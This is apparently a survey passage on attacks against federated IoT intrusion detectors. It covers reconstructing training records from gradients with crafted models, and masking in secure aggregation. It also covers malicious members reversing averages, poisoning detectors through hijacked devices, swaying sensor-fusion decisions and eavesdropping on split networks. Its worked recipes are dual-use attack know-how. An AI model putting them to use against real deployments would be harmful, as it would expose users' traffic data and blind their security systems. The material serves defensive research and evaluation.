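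*FedDef* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies this calculation to federated intrusion detectors. The result is a record with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1, and the server needs each feature's range to convert it back into packets and bytes. In Rey and colleagues' design, the server already has these ranges, because every participant sends its exact minimum and maximum for all 115 features before training to agree on a common scale. Even without an attack, these 230 numbers reveal details such as how much traffic a device sent in its busiest minute. Fixing the ranges in advance would avoid this disclosure.

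### Batches and crafted models

Participants normally compute an update from a batch of records. The same division then gives a weighted mixture of them:

mixture = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_B x_B, where αⱼ = gⱼ / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

Here xⱼ is a whole record, gⱼ is its contribution to the unit's bias gradient and B is the number of records in the batch. Suppose two records have packet counts of 0.2 and 0.8 and contributions of 0.01 and 0.03. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, which is neither record's count. If the second contribution were −0.005, the result would be −0.4, which is impossible because a packet count can't be negative. Chen and colleagues prove that the simple calculation fails for batches of more than one record.

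A batch protects its records less when they resemble one another, because a mixture of near copies is close to each of them. It also fails to protect a record that is the only one to activate some unit. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite attacks that separate up to 200 records without tampering, if the batch has fewer records than the input has features. They consider this condition rare for tables of numbers, but Rey and colleagues' batches of eight or 64 records with 115 features would satisfy it. Their network may have been safer only because these attacks exploit the zeros that ReLU units produce, while its units respond at least slightly to every record.

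A dishonest server can go further by choosing the weights it sends out. In the attack by Diana and colleagues, every unit in the first layer gets the same weights but a different bias, so each unit activates only when a record's weighted sum exceeds that unit's threshold. Suppose three records have sums of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A unit with a threshold of 0.4 responds to the last two, and a unit with a threshold of 0.6 responds only to the last. The server sets the later layers so that the record at 0.9 contributes equally to both units' gradients. Subtracting one unit's gradients from the other's then leaves only the contribution of the record at 0.5, and the server recovers that record by dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient.

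The server doesn't know the sums beforehand, so it searches for them over several rounds, placing new thresholds wherever records remain. An algebraic test shows when only one record lies between two thresholds. The test matters for numerical data because an attacker can't recognise a badly reconstructed row of numbers the way they can a badly reconstructed photograph.

With 1,000 units in the first layer, the attack recovered all 2,048 records of a participant's income data within 11 rounds, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when given information about how close together the records were. On smartphone motion data, the earlier attack needed at least twice as many rounds to identify all the records.

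The main experiments assume the participant takes one gradient step per round on all its data and accepts any model it receives, but a gateway could refuse a model whose first-layer units all have the same weights. The botnet detector of Zakariyya and colleagues has only 128 units in that layer, so a server could test far fewer thresholds per round.

### Reconstructions from traffic and sensor data

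Training for longer between uploads makes it harder to recover the training data exactly from an update. When Rey and colleagues averaged models only 30 times, each update reflected four passes through 79,000 records. But *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks now extend to large batches and to information that accumulates over many rounds.

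Where division doesn't work, an attacker can start with an invented record, calculate the update it would produce, and keep adjusting the record until that update resembles the real one. *TS-Inverse* (2025) adapts this search to forecasting models by favouring reconstructions with regular cycles and trends. On four time-series datasets, its reconstruction error was between a tenth and a half of that of earlier attacks. Models built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a component designed for sequences, were harder to attack. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that three object detectors also resisted reconstruction when they computed their updates in normal training mode. How much an update leaks therefore depends heavily on the network, and a small fully connected traffic detector is one of the easier targets.

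Chen and colleagues measured the leak on four intrusion datasets by comparing real traffic records with reconstructed ones. Existing defences gave little protection. They then used the reconstructions to prepare adversarial traffic, some of which evaded *Kitsune*. Updates can therefore give an attacker examples of the victim's own traffic, which outsiders usually lack. However, part of this attack generated records from random noise, and such records may not correspond to a working attack.

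The defence trains on altered records, chosen to be as different as possible from the real ones while producing nearly the same gradients. Early in training, it scored 1.5 to 7 times higher than the next best defence on the study's privacy measure. None of the traffic prepared from records reconstructed under this defence evaded *Kitsune*. With the best settings, accuracy fell by at most 3%.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

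Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In one version, each pair of devices agrees on a random number. One device adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose the doorbell and thermostat agree on 250, the thermostat and baby monitor on 900, and the baby monitor and doorbell on 400.

| Device | Records × value | Random numbers | Sent to the server |
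|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doorbell | 600 | +250 − 400 | 450 |
| Thermostat | 600 | −250 + 900 | 1,250 |
| Baby monitor | 1,800 | −900 + 400 | 1,300 |

The numbers sent still add up to 3,000, so the new weight is 0.30 as before. A real system draws the random numbers from a range so large that nobody can learn anything about the originals from the masked values.

The server can now recover only a mixture of records from all the devices, which means 6,400 records if 100 gateways contribute 64 each. A crafted model could still extract a single record in principle, because the sum behaves like one very large batch, but the server would not know whose record it was. The protection also depends on who takes part, because a server that controls two of the three devices can subtract their values from the sum to obtain the third.

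Chen and colleagues point out that secure aggregation needs special preparation and can require substantial resources. It also does not limit what the sum of the updates reveals. Zaman and colleagues note that federated learning needs additional methods for a formal privacy guarantee, such as applying differential privacy to the updates.

### Dishonest members

A dishonest member can damage the shared model by sending a false update. With eight members and plain averaging, it can reverse the average update by multiplying its own by −15, because (7 − 15)/8 = −1. It can also return the previous model multiplied by −7, which cancels the previous model out of the seven honest submissions and leaves only their latest changes. Training normally on flipped labels is less conspicuous.

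Rey and colleagues tried all three methods with one, two or three dishonest members out of eight (12.5%, 25% or 37.5%). Under plain averaging, a single member using either of the first two methods consistently made the detector give every record the same label. F1 fell to about 10% if that label was "attack" and to 0% if it was "normal". In the second case, accuracy would still be 95%, because 95% of the records were normal.

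They then replaced the average with the median and the trimmed mean, which are more robust. The median takes the middle value of each weight, and the trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. If the thermostat in the first example sends −15 instead of 0.60, the average of the three values is −4.83, but the median is 0.20.

The median gave the best results overall, but it was unreliable. With one dishonest member, its F1 averaged 90% under flipped labels and 92% under the cancelling attack, but fell to 0% in at least one of the 45 runs in both cases. With three members flipping labels, its F1 averaged about 14%. The trimmed mean failed when there were more dishonest members than values it discarded at each end, and even one member with flipped labels could reduce its F1 to 0%.

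Plain averaging did better than the robust methods against flipped labels. Flipping labels produces weights of ordinary size, so the robust methods may have nothing extreme to discard, while the honest majority can outweigh the dishonest devices in an average. The results also varied with which device was dishonest, and eight participants are too few to show how far these findings would hold in a large network.

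### Poisoning through a hijacked device

The dishonest members in that experiment controlled their own training, but Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) show in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* that an attacker may not need to control any participant. They attacked a system in which home gateways jointly train one GRU-based anomaly detector for each type of device. The attacker hijacks a camera or sensor behind a gateway and makes it send a little malicious traffic among its normal packets. The honest gateway records the mixture as normal behaviour and trains on it.

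The malicious traffic must be sparse enough to avoid detection during training. In tests with five device types, it could reach on average 36.7% of the volume of normal traffic before the detector raised an alarm. In a simulation of 100 gateways using data from a Netatmo device, the finished detector accepted all malicious traffic as normal when 20% of the gateways had a hijacked device and malicious traffic was 35% of the normal volume. It still classified all normal traffic correctly, so a test on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the problem. The attack succeeded completely unless 5% of the gateways or fewer were affected.

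Two defences failed. The first sorts the participants' models into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster. When 25 of the 100 models were poisoned, it caught those trained with 30% malicious traffic but missed those trained with 20%, and after three rounds the detector accepted all the attack traffic. The second defence shrinks large updates and adds noise. The attack overcame it within four rounds, and at the highest noise level the detector also raised false alarms on 5.8% of normal samples.

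Hijacking a device in 20% of all homes would be a large operation, but each type of device has its own model, so an attacker would need only 20% of the participating homes that own that type. If 50 participating homes own a certain sensor, the attacker would need to hijack ten sensors. Models for rare devices may therefore be the easiest to poison, and the training records of these devices may also be the easiest to identify.

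### Honest devices can look dishonest

Robust averaging works best when honest participants send similar weights, but different types of device may send different weights because their traffic differs. In the three-device example, the thermostat's 0.60 may be the right value for its traffic or may come from an attacker, and the server receives the same number either way. If the server uses the median, the result is 0.30 and the thermostat's value has no effect, so the detector could raise more false alarms on thermostats.

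The N-BaIoT devices differ enough for this to matter. Autoencoders trained on one device flagged about 40% of another's normal traffic. Rey and colleagues acknowledge that most mathematical guarantees for robust averaging do not apply when participants' data differ this way. *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks* (2022) reached similar conclusions with sensors that monitor the radio spectrum. The median and trimmed mean helped until the share of dishonest participants grew too large, but the median could be unstable when participants differed, and it was hard to decide how many values to trim.

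Training a separate model for each device type makes honest participants more alike. Nguyen and colleagues did this and gave each simulated gateway a share of the same device's data, but the poisoned models still went undetected. Real homes use the same product in different ways, which would make a poisoned model even harder to detect.

Secure aggregation makes the problem worse because it hides the individual values the server needs to calculate a median. The server cannot tell from the masked values 450, 1,250 and 1,300 which device sent a strange update, or whether the update is strange because the device is unusual or its owner is dishonest.

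One compromise is to add up the updates securely in small groups and take the median of the group averages. But if 20% of participants are dishonest, only about 11% of groups of ten would have no dishonest members (0.8¹⁰). The server could also test each new shared model on recorded attacks before sending it out. This would expose a detector that always gives the same answer, but it would reveal a backdoor like that of Nguyen and colleagues only if the test included the traffic the attacker had planted.

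### Swaying a joint decision

Devices can also make a decision together without jointly training a model. In a sensor network, a fusion centre combines many sensors' reports into one decision, such as whether a radio channel is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attacker who controls some of the sensors and sees the centre's decisions, but does not know how it makes them.

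The attacker trains a neural network to predict the centre's decision from the controlled sensors alone. These sensors report honestly when the network's confidence is high, to avoid attention, and change their reports when it is low, to push the decision the other way. A simple vote among 20 sensors shows why this timing helps. Eight dishonest sensors can decide the result if the 12 honest ones split seven to five, but they lose if all 12 agree.

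When the attacker controlled eight of the 20 sensors, up to 83% of the attacks changed the centre's decision. Eight sensors are 40% of the total, which is more than the small part the paper describes. The success rate also covers only the decisions that the attacker chose to attack. If those were 5% of all decisions, the attack would change about 4% of the total. The success rate fell to 72% when the confidence threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

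The simulation used 10,000 artificial samples drawn from two bell-shaped distributions, and the centre used a support vector machine. Real sensors in one place often make the same errors, so the attacker might find more or fewer uncertain moments than in the simulation. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the centre's decisions secret, because the attacker needs them to train the network.

### Networks split between a device and the cloud

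A device that cannot run a whole network may run the first layers and send their outputs to a cloud server, which runs the rest. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, examined what an eavesdropper who does not know the weights of either part can do with these intermediate outputs.

The eavesdropper trains a surrogate to reproduce the intermediate signals as well as the final answers. An image network's signals arrive as a long list of numbers, so the eavesdropper first uses statistical relationships between the numbers to work out how they were arranged as a grid. Training on the signals makes the surrogate a better copy because they contain far more information than the final answers about how the target processes an image.

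On CIFAR-10 images, PGD perturbations made with an ordinary surrogate fooled the target 61% of the time. Training the surrogate on the intercepted signals raised the rate to 96%. For an attack that also queried the target, the rate rose from 69% to 96%. Encrypting the connection would stop this kind of eavesdropping, but the researchers point out that many IoT connections are unprotected or badly configured.

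The experiments used images, and there is less reason to split a traffic detector's network this way. In the N-BaIoT detector of Zakariyya and colleagues, the first hidden layer turns 115 inputs into 128 outputs, so a device would transmit more data by sending those outputs than by sending the record itself at the same precision.
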